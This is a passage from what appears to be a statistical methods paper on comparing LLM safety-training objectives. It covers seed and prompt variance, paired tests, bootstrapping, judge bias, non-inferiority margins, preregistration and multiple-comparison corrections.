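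The same arithmetic applies to base models. If a team trains $m_B$ base models and gives each one $m_S$ post-training seeds, the variance from training is $\sigma_B^2/m_B + \sigma_S^2/(m_B m_S)$, where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between base models and $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance between post-training seeds. In Chang and colleagues' results, the standard error was 2.93 points with one base model and four seeds, and 2.43 points with two base models and one seed each, even though the second design used half as many post-training runs.

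A comparison of objectives usually avoids part of this problem because both objectives start from the same base model, so whatever that model adds to both scores cancels in the difference. The difference still includes any advantage that one objective has only on that base model. A team that uses one base model can therefore draw conclusions only about that model, however many seeds it runs. Nguyen and colleagues trained on two base models, which is better but still too few to estimate how much an advantage varies between base models.

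### Pairing on prompts and on runs

Suppose that models Q and R, which gave 20 and 30 harmful answers, had answered the same 500 prompts. Suppose also that both gave a harmful answer to 15 of them. That leaves 5 prompts where only Q failed and 15 where only R did. For each prompt $j$, let $d_j$ be R's result minus Q's, so that it is 1, 0 or −1. The standard error of the average difference is

$$\operatorname{SE}(\bar d) = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}, \qquad s_d^2 = s_Q^2 + s_R^2 - 2\,r\,s_Q s_R$$

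where $s_Q$ and $s_R$ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores across prompts and $r$ is the correlation between them. The difference is still 2 points, but its standard error falls from about 1.4 to 0.9 points, and the lower bound rises from slightly below zero to 0.5. Q is then shown to be safer than R, though this is still a result about two models.

When scores are yes or no, McNemar's test uses the same information. It is based only on the 20 prompts on which the models disagreed. The probability that fair coin flips would split them 5 to 15, or more unevenly, in Q's favour is about 2%. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) used this test in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* to compare their Brazilian Portuguese model with four others on 218 harmful and 184 harmless prompts. They had enlarged these sets from 16 and 34 because a gap such as 94% against 75% is inconclusive with 16 prompts.

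Pairing scores by prompt helps most when the two models fail on the same prompts. In Chang and colleagues' data, after correcting for sampling noise, per-prompt refusal rates correlated at 0.98 between models that shared a base model and differed only in post-training seed, and at 0.81 between models from different pretraining runs on the same data. Models trained with different objectives may agree less. When the team replaced the safety part of the fine-tuning data, the new models' refusal rates correlated at only 0.56 with those of earlier models with the same base.

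Training runs can be paired as well. For each seed, the team trains one model with A and one with B from the same fine-tuned starting point, on the same examples in the same order. Let $d_i$ now be A's average score minus B's in pair $i$, over the full set of prompts. The estimate of the difference between the objectives is the average $\bar d$ of the $m$ pairs, and a lower bound with 95% confidence is

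$$\bar d - t_{0.95,\,m-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt m}$$

with $s_d$ now the standard deviation across pairs. Suppose that five pairs give A leads in win rate of 4.1, 1.2, 3.4, 0.3 and 3.5 points. The average is 2.5, the standard error is 0.74 and the value from the t-table is 2.13, so the bound is 0.9 points. With only the first two pairs the average would be slightly higher, at 2.65, but the t-value for two pairs is 6.31 and the bound would be −6.5. Two runs per objective are better than one mainly because they reveal that there is a problem.

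Matching the seeds may make $s_d$ smaller, but this has to be measured. If each objective's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the standard deviation of the difference is 2.8 when the paired runs are unrelated and 2.0 when they correlate at 0.5. Sharing a starting model probably helps, because that model often tends towards refusing or complying before preference optimisation begins. Sharing the order of examples may not help, since an order that makes A's model more cautious need not do the same under B's loss. Even if matching doesn't help, its main drawback is a somewhat larger critical t-value than for unmatched runs.

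### A bootstrap over prompts and runs

The bound from five pairs allows for new training runs but keeps the prompts fixed, because all the models answered the same ones. The bootstrap can allow for both. It is a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For this purpose the team arranges the results in a table with one row per pair of runs and one column per prompt, where each cell holds A's score minus B's. Then it proceeds as follows:

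1. Draw $m$ rows at random with replacement, so that some pairs of runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Independently, draw $n$ columns with replacement, and use these same columns for every drawn row.
3. Average the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet, counting repeated ones as often as they appear.
4. Repeat the first three steps, say, 10,000 times and sort the averages.
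5. Take the 5th percentile as the lower bound with 95% confidence.

Each cell contains a difference, so every draw preserves the pairing. With five pairs and 2,000 prompts, drawing individual cells instead of whole rows and columns would treat the 10,000 cells as independent and give an interval that is much too narrow. If the prompts are versions of a smaller set of requests, each column drawn should be one request with all its versions.

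The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few runs. When three rows are resampled with replacement, one draw in nine picks the same row three times. On average, the bootstrap then underestimates the variance between runs by a third, or by a fifth with five pairs. When Chang and colleagues resampled their three base models to get an interval for a different quantity, 117 of 1,000 draws contained only one distinct base model and were useless for that interval. The bootstrap also overestimates the variance specific to single cells about threefold, but that part is small with thousands of prompts. A team with fewer than about ten pairs should also report the bound from the t-table and rely on the lower of the two.

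### Evaluation settings that change the ranking

Scores depend partly on evaluators' decisions, such as how to word the instructions around each question. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured the effect of such decisions in *SafetyRepro* by testing three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks for truthfulness, bias, hate speech and needless refusals. They varied the prompt template, the temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method, which gave up to 48 configurations per benchmark. Every configuration of a benchmark used the same set of just under 300 questions, so the choice of questions could not explain any change in scores.

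On every benchmark, at least one pair of models swapped ranks between configurations. On XSTest, all six possible rankings of the three models occurred, and five remained when Li and colleagues excluded the less common configurations. An evaluator who wanted a particular model to win could have found a defensible configuration that ranked it first.

The study counts any change of order, however small, and with 300 questions one answer is worth a third of a point, so nearly tied models change places easily. The researchers also chose which configurations to include, so the share that reverses a ranking does not measure how often reversals happen in practice. Still, on three of the four benchmarks where models wrote free text, the configuration explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model.

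More prompts do not help here, since they would only make the estimate under each configuration more precise. A team comparing two objectives should choose one configuration before training, use it for both, and then repeat the evaluation with a few others to see whether the difference keeps its sign.

### Judge errors that differ between objectives

Suppose a judge recognises a share $s$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. If the true harm rate is $r$, the measured rate is on average

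$$q = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

When the judge flags the same share $s$ of harmful answers and the same share $f$ of harmless answers for both objectives, the measured difference in harm rates is $(s-f)$ times the true one. The gap looks smaller but keeps its direction, provided that the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones. When the error rates differ between objectives, the measured gap can have the wrong direction or appear where there is no true difference. For example, suppose objectives A and B both have a true harm rate of 4%, and the judge catches 95% of harmful answers. If it wrongly flags 1% of A's harmless answers and 3% of B's, perhaps because B's refusals describe the danger in more detail, it will report harm rates of 4.8% for A and 6.7% for B. This false gap of 1.9 points might pass for chance on 500 prompts but would look like firm evidence on 50,000.

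Differences of this kind are plausible because objectives change how a model writes as well as what it agrees to do. Menezes and colleagues cite earlier work in which judge models rated refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than people did, and other work in which an answer's style affected safety verdicts. An objective that teaches a model to refuse in a style the judge rates highly will score better even if it doesn't make the model more helpful or harmless.

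Judges can also be far off in absolute terms. When two of the researchers on the 150-model study labelled a sample of answers by hand, they classed 29.7% as non-refusals, while the judge classed 54.9% that way. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the judge's precision depended on the data recipe ($p = 0.32$), but they point out that this does not show that the errors were equal, because they had only about 16 labelled answers per recipe.

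Judges sometimes give no verdict. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge always refused to score answers to two of the six safety questions in one benchmark. The software dropped these questions without warning, and eight earlier reports from the project had given averages over fewer questions than they appeared to. If refusals depend only on the question, the comparison leaves out the same prompts for both objectives. If they depend on the answer, the comparison may leave out one objective's worst answers. A model with 30 harmful answers to 500 prompts has a harm rate of 6%, but if the judge refuses to score 10 of those 30, the reported rate is 4.1%. Teams should report the number of scored answers for each objective, and can recalculate the result with every unscored answer counted as harmful.

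The labels on the prompts can be wrong too. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to check prompts that their software had labelled harmful or harmless. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some refusals counted as needless were probably justified. These errors penalise the more cautious objective, because a model trained with it refuses more of the mislabelled prompts.

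The easiest way to check whether a result depends on the judge is to rescore the answers with a second one. Neuwinger and colleagues rescored 5,000 answers with two judges from another model family, and their main results kept the same direction. In Larsen's study, replacing a Llama judge with Claude 3.5 Haiku lowered the share of prompts whose labels changed from 32% to 27.3% for one model. However, agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can make the same mistake. When the two judges used by Chang and colleagues agreed, human labels differed from theirs in 5% to 9% of cases.

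Human labels can correct the comparison for the judge's bias. People label a random sample of answers from each objective, A and B, without knowing which objective produced an answer or how the judge rated it. Let $b_A$ be the judge's harm rate minus the human harm rate on A's sample, and $b_B$ the same for B. Subtracting $b_A - b_B$ from the judge's measured difference in harm rates (A minus B) removes the bias on average, to the extent that the human labels are right.

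The correction adds uncertainty. The judge in the 150-model study agreed with people on about 88% of answers. At that level of agreement, with 400 labelled answers per objective, the correction has a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is larger than many of the differences in harm that researchers want to detect. With 2,000 per objective, the standard error is still 1.1 points. A judge that disagrees with people less often needs fewer labels, so a team may save money by testing several judges on a small labelled set before scoring anything else.

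## Setting the non-inferiority margin in advance

Variation across prompts, judges and training runs often gives a comparison of training objectives a standard error of a point or more, so many comparisons will find no significant difference. Such a result does not show that the new objective is as safe as the old one. Suppose a team tests one model from each objective on separate sets of 200 prompts and finds harm rates of 7% for A and 5% for B. The difference of 2 points has a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval from −2.7 to 6.7. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes a difference of 6 points, which would make A about twice as harmful as B.

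Hemerik (2026) explains in *Multiple Testing* that a researcher who fails to reject a null hypothesis makes no claim. Treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety would also reward researchers for running small experiments. If the true harm rates are 7% and 5%, an ordinary two-sided test misses the difference about 87% of the time with 200 prompts per model, 24% with 2,000 and 1% with 5,000.

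### Non-inferiority, superiority and equivalence

Let $\Delta$ be A's true score minus B's, on a scale where higher is better. For helpfulness at a harm limit $c$, $\Delta$ is the difference $D(c)$ between the frontiers. For a claim that one model is no more harmful than another, it is B's harm rate minus A's. With a margin $\delta$, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: \Delta \le -\delta \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: \Delta > -\delta$$

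The null hypothesis is that A is worse by at least the margin, so a lack of data now counts against A. The team calculates a lower confidence bound $L$ for $\Delta$ and declares A non-inferior if $L > -\delta$. To show superiority, it needs $L > 0$. To show equivalence, it also needs an upper bound $U$ and must find that $L > -\delta$ and $U < \delta$. If each bound has 95% confidence, the two together form a 90% interval. Here are some possible results with a margin of 2 points:

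| 90% interval for Δ | Superior? | Non-inferior? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −0.5 to 3.5 | No | Yes | No |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −1.6 to −0.4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −3.0 to 3.0 | No | No | No |

In the fourth row, A is significantly worse than B and still non-inferior, because the loss is real but smaller than the team had agreed to accept. A report that mentions only the non-inferiority would mislead its readers. The last row is inconclusive, even though the estimated difference is zero.

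A team proposing a new objective rarely needs to show equivalence, because it isn't a problem if the objective turns out to be much better. Non-inferiority is the useful claim when A has an advantage elsewhere, which in the claim about frontiers means a lead at one or more of the harm limits. At a single limit, the team can check the same bound first against $-\delta$ and then against zero without increasing the risk of error, because both conclusions are correct whenever the bound is correct.

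### What clinical trials can and cannot lend

Non-inferiority testing comes from medicine. When an effective treatment for a serious disease exists, doctors usually cannot ethically give some patients a placebo, so they compare a new drug with the old one. In *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes two margins for such trials. The larger one is the whole benefit of the old drug over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. If the new drug is worse than the old one by less than this margin, it still has some effect. The smaller one is the largest loss of benefit that doctors would accept.

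The guidance illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had shown that the older drug streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. The FDA decided that a substitute should not lose more than half of this benefit, and it cautiously took half of the lower bound, which gave a margin of 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out an increase in mortality larger than this margin, and reteplase went on the market.

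The 2016 guidance covers whether drugs work but not whether they are safe. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) covers both in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). One aim it lists is to show that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount, which is close to what must be shown to support a claim about harm rates.

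In a non-inferiority trial without a placebo group, a useless new drug can pass if the old drug happened not to work in those patients. EMA considers a three-group trial that includes a placebo the best design scientifically, but often hard to justify ethically. Comparing training objectives doesn't raise this ethical problem, so a team can also run the starting model, from before preference optimisation, on the same prompts. If the established objective doesn't clearly beat the starting model, perhaps because the dangerous requests are so blatant that every model refuses them, a finding that the new objective is non-inferior to the established one means very little.

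Careless measurement is also more dangerous in a non-inferiority test, where it can hide real losses, than in a superiority test, where it mostly hides real improvements. Both agencies warn about this. Suppose a judge recognises 70% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It shrinks every difference in harm to 65% of its true size, so a true increase of 3 points shows up as 1.95 points on average, just inside a margin of 2. Including prompts that no model would answer harmfully has a similar effect. If they make up half of the test, every difference in harm is half as large as it would be on the other prompts alone. The team should therefore correct for the judge's errors before applying the margin, and choose the margin for a particular set of prompts.

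### Setting the margin from a tolerable loss

The most direct way to choose $\delta$ is to work out what a loss would mean in practice. If a service receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day, each additional percentage point in the harm rate means 100 more harmful answers a day, and the people accountable for the service can decide how many are too many. It is harder to judge how much a point of helpfulness matters, but a team can at least work out how many answers it affects. A drop of 2 points in win rate means that, on balance, one answer in 50 goes from beating the reference answer to losing to it.

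The FDA accepts a larger margin for a drug that has another important advantage, such as better safety. By the same reasoning, a team might tolerate a larger loss of helpfulness from an objective that needs much less computing power, if the team also demonstrates the saving.

Margins do not transfer well from one field to another. In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) tested whether their company's detector of AI-generated speech is equally accurate for different groups of speakers. They used a margin of 2 points in either direction and noted that three large clinical trials had used wider margins of 3.5, 8 and 12 points. But those trials measured recurrent blood clots or death, repeat antibiotic treatment, and suppression of HIV. Their margins are little help to a telephone company deciding how many more errors it can accept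 for one group of callers. EMA wrote in its earlier guideline of 2005 that no rule can cover all clinical situations, and a rule that covers both medicine and software is even less likely.

### Setting it from a share of a known benefit

When a team doesn't know what loss is tolerable, it can require the new objective to keep a fixed share of the old one's benefit, as the FDA did with reteplase. If DPO beats the starting model by 8 points of win rate at a harm limit of 4%, with a lower bound of 6 points, then keeping half of that lower bound gives a margin of 3 points. The margin depends heavily on the baseline used to measure the benefit.

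Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, used such a rule for image generators that they trained partly on the generators' own judgement of their images. Their comparator was a method in which a separate model scored every image. They wanted to know whether cheaper methods, which sent only a small share of images to outside scorers, were no worse. Their margin was

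$$\delta = \max\left\{\tfrac12\,(U_{\text{all}} - U_{\text{none}}),\; 2\,\mathrm{SE}_0\right\}$$

where $U_{\text{all}}$ is the comparator's score on a benchmark, $U_{\text{none}}$ is the score after training without any outside scoring, and $\mathrm{SE}_0$ is the standard error of the pretrained generator's score, from a bootstrap over prompts. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images match their prompts, the scores for one generator were 56.0 and 44.9, so the margin was 5.55 points.

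However, training without outside scoring had lowered the generator's score from 49.5 to 44.9, so 4.6 points of the comparator's 11.1-point gain only undo that damage. Measured from the pretrained generator, the gain is 6.5 points, and half of that is 3.25. On the second benchmark, DPG-Bench, the margin put the lowest acceptable score at 76.75, slightly below the 76.9 the generator scored before training.

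The choice of baseline affected some verdicts. Two of the cheaper methods passed even though their 95% intervals were entirely below zero on both benchmarks. Their lower bounds on GenEval were −5.12 and −4.30, so both would have failed with a margin of 3.25. Chen and Pan's main result does not depend on the margin, because their full method beat the comparator outright while sending one image in 16 to the outside scorers.

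For training objectives, the natural baseline is the starting model. Any established objective would look very beneficial compared with a model that collapsed during training, so the margin would be far too wide. The team should also use the lower confidence bound of the benefit rather than the point estimate, since overestimating the benefit also makes the margin too wide.

### Setting it from the resolution of the measurement

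Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, compared models that choose from a list of options and assign a probability to each. Brom used a margin of 2 points for differences in accuracy. The preregistration (a plan fixed before the experiment) set this margin for one comparison, and Brom kept it for all later ones. Brom acknowledges that the margin is based on the resolution of the measurement, not on how much a loss of accuracy would matter. With 2,000 items and an accuracy near 95%, the 95% interval extends about one point to either side, and Brom judged 2 points to be the smallest margin that a paired comparison could show.

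Brom also defines a margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, which the resolution of a test cannot determine. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 93% means 40% more errors. The paper acknowledges the problem by advising anyone for whom errors have serious consequences to use a smaller margin. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, lists a known noise floor as an acceptable basis for a margin, along with service agreements and energy budgets, but noise is a weaker justification than either.

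The trouble is clearest when the margin grows with the noise. If a team sets $\delta$ at twice the standard error of the comparison, A passes when

$$\hat\Delta - 1.65\,\mathrm{SE} > -2\,\mathrm{SE}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \hat\Delta > -0.35\,\mathrm{SE}$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated difference. Suppose A is really 3 points worse. With a standard error of 1 point, the margin is 2 points and A passes only 0.4% of the time. With a standard error of 5 points, the margin is 10 points and A passes 40% of the time, so the team can improve A's chances by collecting less data. With the margin fixed at 2 points, A would pass the noisier experiment only about 3% of the time.

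Chen and Pan's rule includes a term of this kind, although they estimate the noise from the pretrained generator rather than from the comparison itself. Their margin is the larger of this term and half the comparator's gain. In their experiments, half the gain was always larger, so noise never set the margin. But with a quarter as many prompts, the noise term for their second generator on GenEval would have doubled from 2.3 to about 4.6 points, raising the margin from 3.7 to about 4.6.

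The team should choose the number of prompts based on the resolution it needs. If 2,000 are too few to rule out the largest tolerable loss, it needs more or has to report an inconclusive result.

### Absolute and relative margins

One more harmful answer per hundred is a small change for a model with a harm rate of 20%, but it doubles the harm from a model at 1%. A relative margin limits the ratio of the harm rates instead of the difference. The table gives the highest harm rate that each kind of margin would accept from A:

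| B's harm rate | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 25% |
| 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 1.25% |

An absolute margin can hide a large relative difference in error rates, as it did with the speech detector. The detector classified 98.7% of recordings correctly for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% for speakers from the west. The 99% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points, so Müller and colleagues declared the two groups equivalent. But the error rates were 1.3% and 2.3%, so the detector was wrong about 77% more often for western speakers.

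Relative margins also transfer better between test sets. The FDA notes that ratios tend to be more stable than differences when the underlying rates vary between populations. If a team adds prompts that no model answers harmfully, both harm rates fall but their ratio stays the same. However, the judge's false alarms distort the ratio. If the true harm rates are 1% and 2%, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 3% of the harmless ones, the measured rates are about 4.0% and 4.9%, so a doubling appears as an increase of about a quarter.

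To test a relative margin $\rho$ on shared prompts, let $a_j$ be 1 if A's answer to prompt $j$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let $b_j$ be the same for B. The team calculates

$$e_j = a_j - (1+\rho)\,b_j$$

for every prompt and declares A non-inferior if the upper confidence bound for the average of $e_j$ is below zero. At very low rates, a relative margin can be needlessly strict, since going from one harmful answer in a million to two is also a doubling. A team can name a harm rate below which it ignores ratios. For helpfulness the choice matters less, because win rates are usually near 50%, where 2 points is always a change of about 4%.

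### How a chain of non-inferior models can drift

Non-inferiority does not carry over from one comparison to the next. If objective B is non-inferior to A, and C is non-inferior to B, each with a margin of 2 points, C may be almost 4 points worse than A, a build-up of losses that medical statisticians call biocreep.

Suppose that each new objective loses 1 point against its predecessor and that the standard error of each comparison is 0.4 points. Each objective then passes about 80% of the time, and each pass is correct because a 1-point loss is within the margin. After five generations, the models are 5 points worse. Losses also accumulate under rules based on a share of the benefit. If every objective keeps only half of its predecessor's benefit, a benefit of 8 points falls to 4, then 2, then 1.

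The remedy is to compare each new objective with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. This is easier for language models than for drugs, because a team that has kept a model's weights can rerun it at any time with new prompts and a new judge. But if the reference objective's models are available only through a company's website, the company may withdraw or change them, and the team then has to retrain them from published instructions.

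### How many prompts a margin requires

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (Bud Ecosystem, 2026), a proposal for evaluating AI systems that check software security, recommends planning the sample size before testing any system. Suppose two models answer the same $n$ prompts, and let $\psi$ be the share of prompts on which their scores differ, for example because only one of them gives a harmful answer. The difference on each prompt is 1, 0 or −1. If its mean is $\Delta$, its variance is $\psi - \Delta^2$ and the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{(\psi-\Delta^2)/n}$.

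With a one-sided error rate of 5%, A passes if the estimate is at least 1.645 standard errors above $-\delta$. The estimate has an 80% chance of landing no more than 0.842 standard errors below its true value $\Delta$. For 80% power (an 80% chance of passing), the distance from $-\delta$ to $\Delta$ must therefore be at least $1.645 + 0.842$ standard errors, which gives

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(\psi - \Delta^2)}{(\Delta + \delta)^2}$$

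If the models get different scores on 20% of prompts, the margin is 2 points and there is no true difference, then $n = 6.18 \times 0.20 / 0.0004$, or about 3,100 prompts. Other assumptions give very different numbers:

| Share scored differently | Margin | True difference | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | A 1 point better | 1,400 |
| 20% | 2 points | None | 3,100 |
| 20% | 2 points | A 1 point worse | 12,400 |
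| 20% | 1 point | None | 12,400 |
| 4% | 1 point | None | 2,500 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. The number also quadruples if the new objective's true loss is half the margin, so a team that expects its objective to be slightly less helpful than the old one should plan for more prompts. The last row is typical of harm rates, since models Q and R got different scores on only 4% of their prompts. Pairing greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. With separate prompts for each model and win rates near 50%, the second row would require about 7,700 prompts per model.

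Testing against a relative margin takes many more prompts when harm is rare. If the models have equal harm rates, and half of each model's harmful answers are to prompts on which the other model also gives a harmful answer, a relative margin of 25% requires about 3,200 prompts at a harm rate of 4% and about 13,000 at 1%.

The team has to estimate $\psi$ in advance, ideally by running earlier models on other prompts of the same kind. Overestimating it wastes some money, while underestimating it makes an inconclusive result more likely.

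All these numbers apply to a comparison of two trained models. Comparing objectives adds uncertainty from variation between training seeds. If A's lead varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, a test on five pairs would show non-inferiority with a 2-point margin a little more than half the time, even with unlimited prompts and no true difference. With eight pairs, it would do so about 80% of the time.

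### What to declare in advance, and what that cannot prevent

Whatever the lower bound turns out to be, some margin would let the objective pass. A team that finds a bound of −1.8 points can always discover reasons why 2 points is a sensible margin. The margin therefore has to be fixed before anyone sees the results, together with the other choices that could change the verdict:

- **Date.** The team publishes the plan with a timestamp before training begins. If it wants to keep the plan private for a while, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that practically no other file would match.
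- **Metric.** The plan names the prompts, the judge and its instructions, the temperature, and the one score on which the claim rests. Krishnamachari warns against reporting many metrics and then emphasising whichever looks best.
- **Limits.** The plan lists the harm limits and the settings that the team will train for each objective.
- **Margin.** The plan gives $\delta$ for each harm limit, says whether it is absolute or relative, and explains where it comes from.
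- **Analysis.** The plan states the numbers of prompts and training runs, the formula for the bound, the confidence level, and the treatment of failed runs and missing verdicts. The confidence level is easy to overlook. FDA and EMA both use 97.5% one-sided bounds for non-inferiority, which would raise the 3,100 prompts above to about 3,900.

Plans often change for good reasons, such as a faulty judge, and a team can still report unplanned analyses if it labels them. Brom labels its 14 claims in a table. Only two are confirmatory, meaning that a preregistration had fixed them, and one of those is that a retraining method failed to meet its preregistered criterion. Without the preregistration, researchers could easily have replaced that criterion with one that the method met.

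The team should also publish the bound so that readers can apply a stricter margin. Chen and Pan let readers do this for one of their cheapest methods, which passes only if the margin is at least 39.6% of the comparator's gain.

A plan published in advance should include the reasons for the margin, because a team can decline to justify an unreasonably wide one, such as 10 points, declare it before training and pass easily. The EMA adds that a result within the margin does not automatically lead to a favourable decision, because the regulator also considers the quality of the trial and the other benefits and risks.

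A timestamp on a registered plan does not show that the team had no results when it wrote it. A clinical trial is hard to run secretly first because it involves hospitals and patients, but a small language model may take only an afternoon to train. A team could try ten objectives, pick the best one and then register a plan to test it. It could also register several plans and mention only the one that worked. Testing with new training seeds and new prompts limits the damage, because an objective that did well by luck is unlikely to be as lucky again. It is safest for someone outside the team to write the prompts after the plan is public and to run the evaluation.

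## Simultaneous confidence bounds and corrections for multiple comparisons

A team that compares two objectives at six harm limits runs six tests, and each of them can go wrong. Suppose the objectives are equally good and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding A ahead. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive across all the tests. For six independent tests, each with a 5% risk, it is about 26%. Tests at different limits share prompts, training runs and often models, so their false positives tend to occur together, and the rate is then below 26%. Whatever the dependence, the rate lies between 5%, the risk for a single test, and 30%, the sum of the six risks.

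Confidence bounds have the same problem. Six independent 95% lower bounds are all correct only 74% of the time. Simultaneous bounds are looser, so that all six are correct at least 95% of the time.

Whether a team needs a correction depends on what it claims. The claim that A has the better frontier means that A trails B by less than the margin $\delta$ at every limit and leads at one or more. The calculations below assume that the team has fixed which setting represents each objective at each limit.

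### When every test has to pass

Let $L_j$ be an ordinary lower bound for $D(c_j)$ with confidence $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false positive, usually 5%. In an intersection-union test, we accept the claim "no worse at every limit" only if $L_j > -\delta$ for every $j$. This test needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

Suppose the claim is false, so $D(c_m) \le -\delta$ at some limit $c_m$. The team accepts the claim only if every bound, including $L_m$, exceeds $-\delta$. If it does, then $L_m > -\delta \ge D(c_m)$, so the bound at $c_m$ is wrong, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$. This holds for any number of limits and any dependence between them.

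Li, Fan and Yang (2026), in *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies*, apply this test to clinical trials in which doctors agree that death matters most but not on how to rank the lesser outcomes. They want to show that a treatment is beneficial under every acceptable ranking. They also prove that the smallest of the ordinary lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound for the smallest effect. For frontiers, this means that

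$$\min_j L_j \le \min_j D(c_j)$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A team can therefore summarise this half of the claim in one number. If the smallest bound is −1.4 points, the claim passes with any margin above 1.4 points that the team fixed in advance.

As with any list of limits, A could still trail at a limit between those listed. In an example from the same paper, the treatment looked beneficial at three thresholds for a meaningful change in quality of life, with a smallest effect of 0.016, but the effect was −0.011 at a threshold between two of them.

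### When one success is enough

The claim "A leads at some limit" is different because any of the six tests can establish it, so it has six chances to pass by luck. It needs adjusted bounds $L^{\text{adj}}_j$, wide enough that if A leads nowhere, the chance of any of them exceeding zero is at most $\alpha$. The full decision rule is then to accept A's frontier as better if

$$L_j > -\delta \ \text{ for every } j, \quad\text{and}\quad L^{\text{adj}}_j > 0 \ \text{ for at least one } j$$

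If the claim is false because A trails by $\delta$ or more at some limit, the left-hand condition holds with probability at most $\alpha$. If it is false because A does not lead at any limit, the right-hand condition holds with probability at most $\alpha$. The team accepts the claim only when both conditions hold, so the two error rates do not add to 10%, and in either case the team accepts a false claim with probability at most $\alpha = 5\%$.

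Researchers usually also want to say where A leads, which requires a stronger guarantee. Hemerik distinguishes weak control of the familywise error rate, which holds only when every null hypothesis is true, from strong control, which holds however many are false. Weak control is enough to claim that A leads somewhere, but claiming that A leads at 4% and 6% requires strong control. With only weak control, if A really does lead at 4%, the error rate for the claim about 6% is no longer controlled.

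The order of the tests matters too. If the team names the limits where A leads only after A has passed the non-inferiority test at every limit, the chance of any false statement stays at 5%. If A is worse at some limit, it fails the non-inferiority test 95% of the time, and the team then names no leads. If A isn't worse at any limit, only the named leads can be false. If the team names leads even after A fails the non-inferiority test, it could make a false statement up to 10% of the time.

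### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni method divides the accepted risk $\alpha$ equally among the tests. With $k$ limits, the team calculates each bound with confidence $1-\alpha/k$, which is 99.2% for six limits at $\alpha = 0.05$. Equivalently, it compares each p-value with $\alpha/k$, where the p-value is the chance of a result at least as favourable to A if A were not ahead. The risks of the separate tests add up to at most $\alpha$, so the method is valid however the tests depend on one another, provided each bound is valid on its own.

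Holm's method starts in the same way but relaxes the threshold after each success:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/k$. If it is larger, stop and claim no leads.
3. Otherwise claim a lead at that limit and compare the next p-value with $\alpha/(k-1)$, the one after with $\alpha/(k-2)$, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold.

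Here are six invented p-values with the thresholds of both methods and of the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which controls a different error rate:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
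| 0.200 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni finds a lead at one limit and Holm at three. Holm never finds fewer leads than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions. Its looser thresholds still keep the probability of any false lead at or below $\alpha$. If A has no lead at $N$ of the $k$ limits, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$, all $N$ of their p-values are above $\alpha/N$. If Holm's method reaches the smallest of these p-values, it has removed at most the other $k-N$ limits, so its threshold is at most $\alpha/N$ and it stops without declaring a false lead.

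Under the decision rule above, the Holm and Bonferroni corrections give the same verdict, because A passes if it leads at any one limit and both corrections use the same threshold for finding a first lead. Holm's advantage is that it can identify more limits at which A leads.

### Why Holm's decisions do not come with bounds

Holm's thresholds do not give simultaneous confidence bounds if they are used directly as confidence levels, with 99.2% for the limit with the smallest p-value, 99% for the next and so on. Suppose there are two limits with independent estimates, at which A's true leads are 10 and 5 standard errors. Holm's method almost always tests the larger lead at 2.5% and the smaller one at 5%, and correctly detects both. But lower bounds at those two levels are both correct with probability $0.975 \times 0.95$, so at least one is wrong 7.4% of the time.

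This is because a bound can be wrong in more ways than a decision can. Once the larger lead is established, "A leads here" can no longer be a false positive, so Holm's method can use the whole 5% for the other limit. But a bound that puts the larger lead at 9 standard errors or more would still be false if the lead were really 8, so part of the 5% must stay reserved for it.

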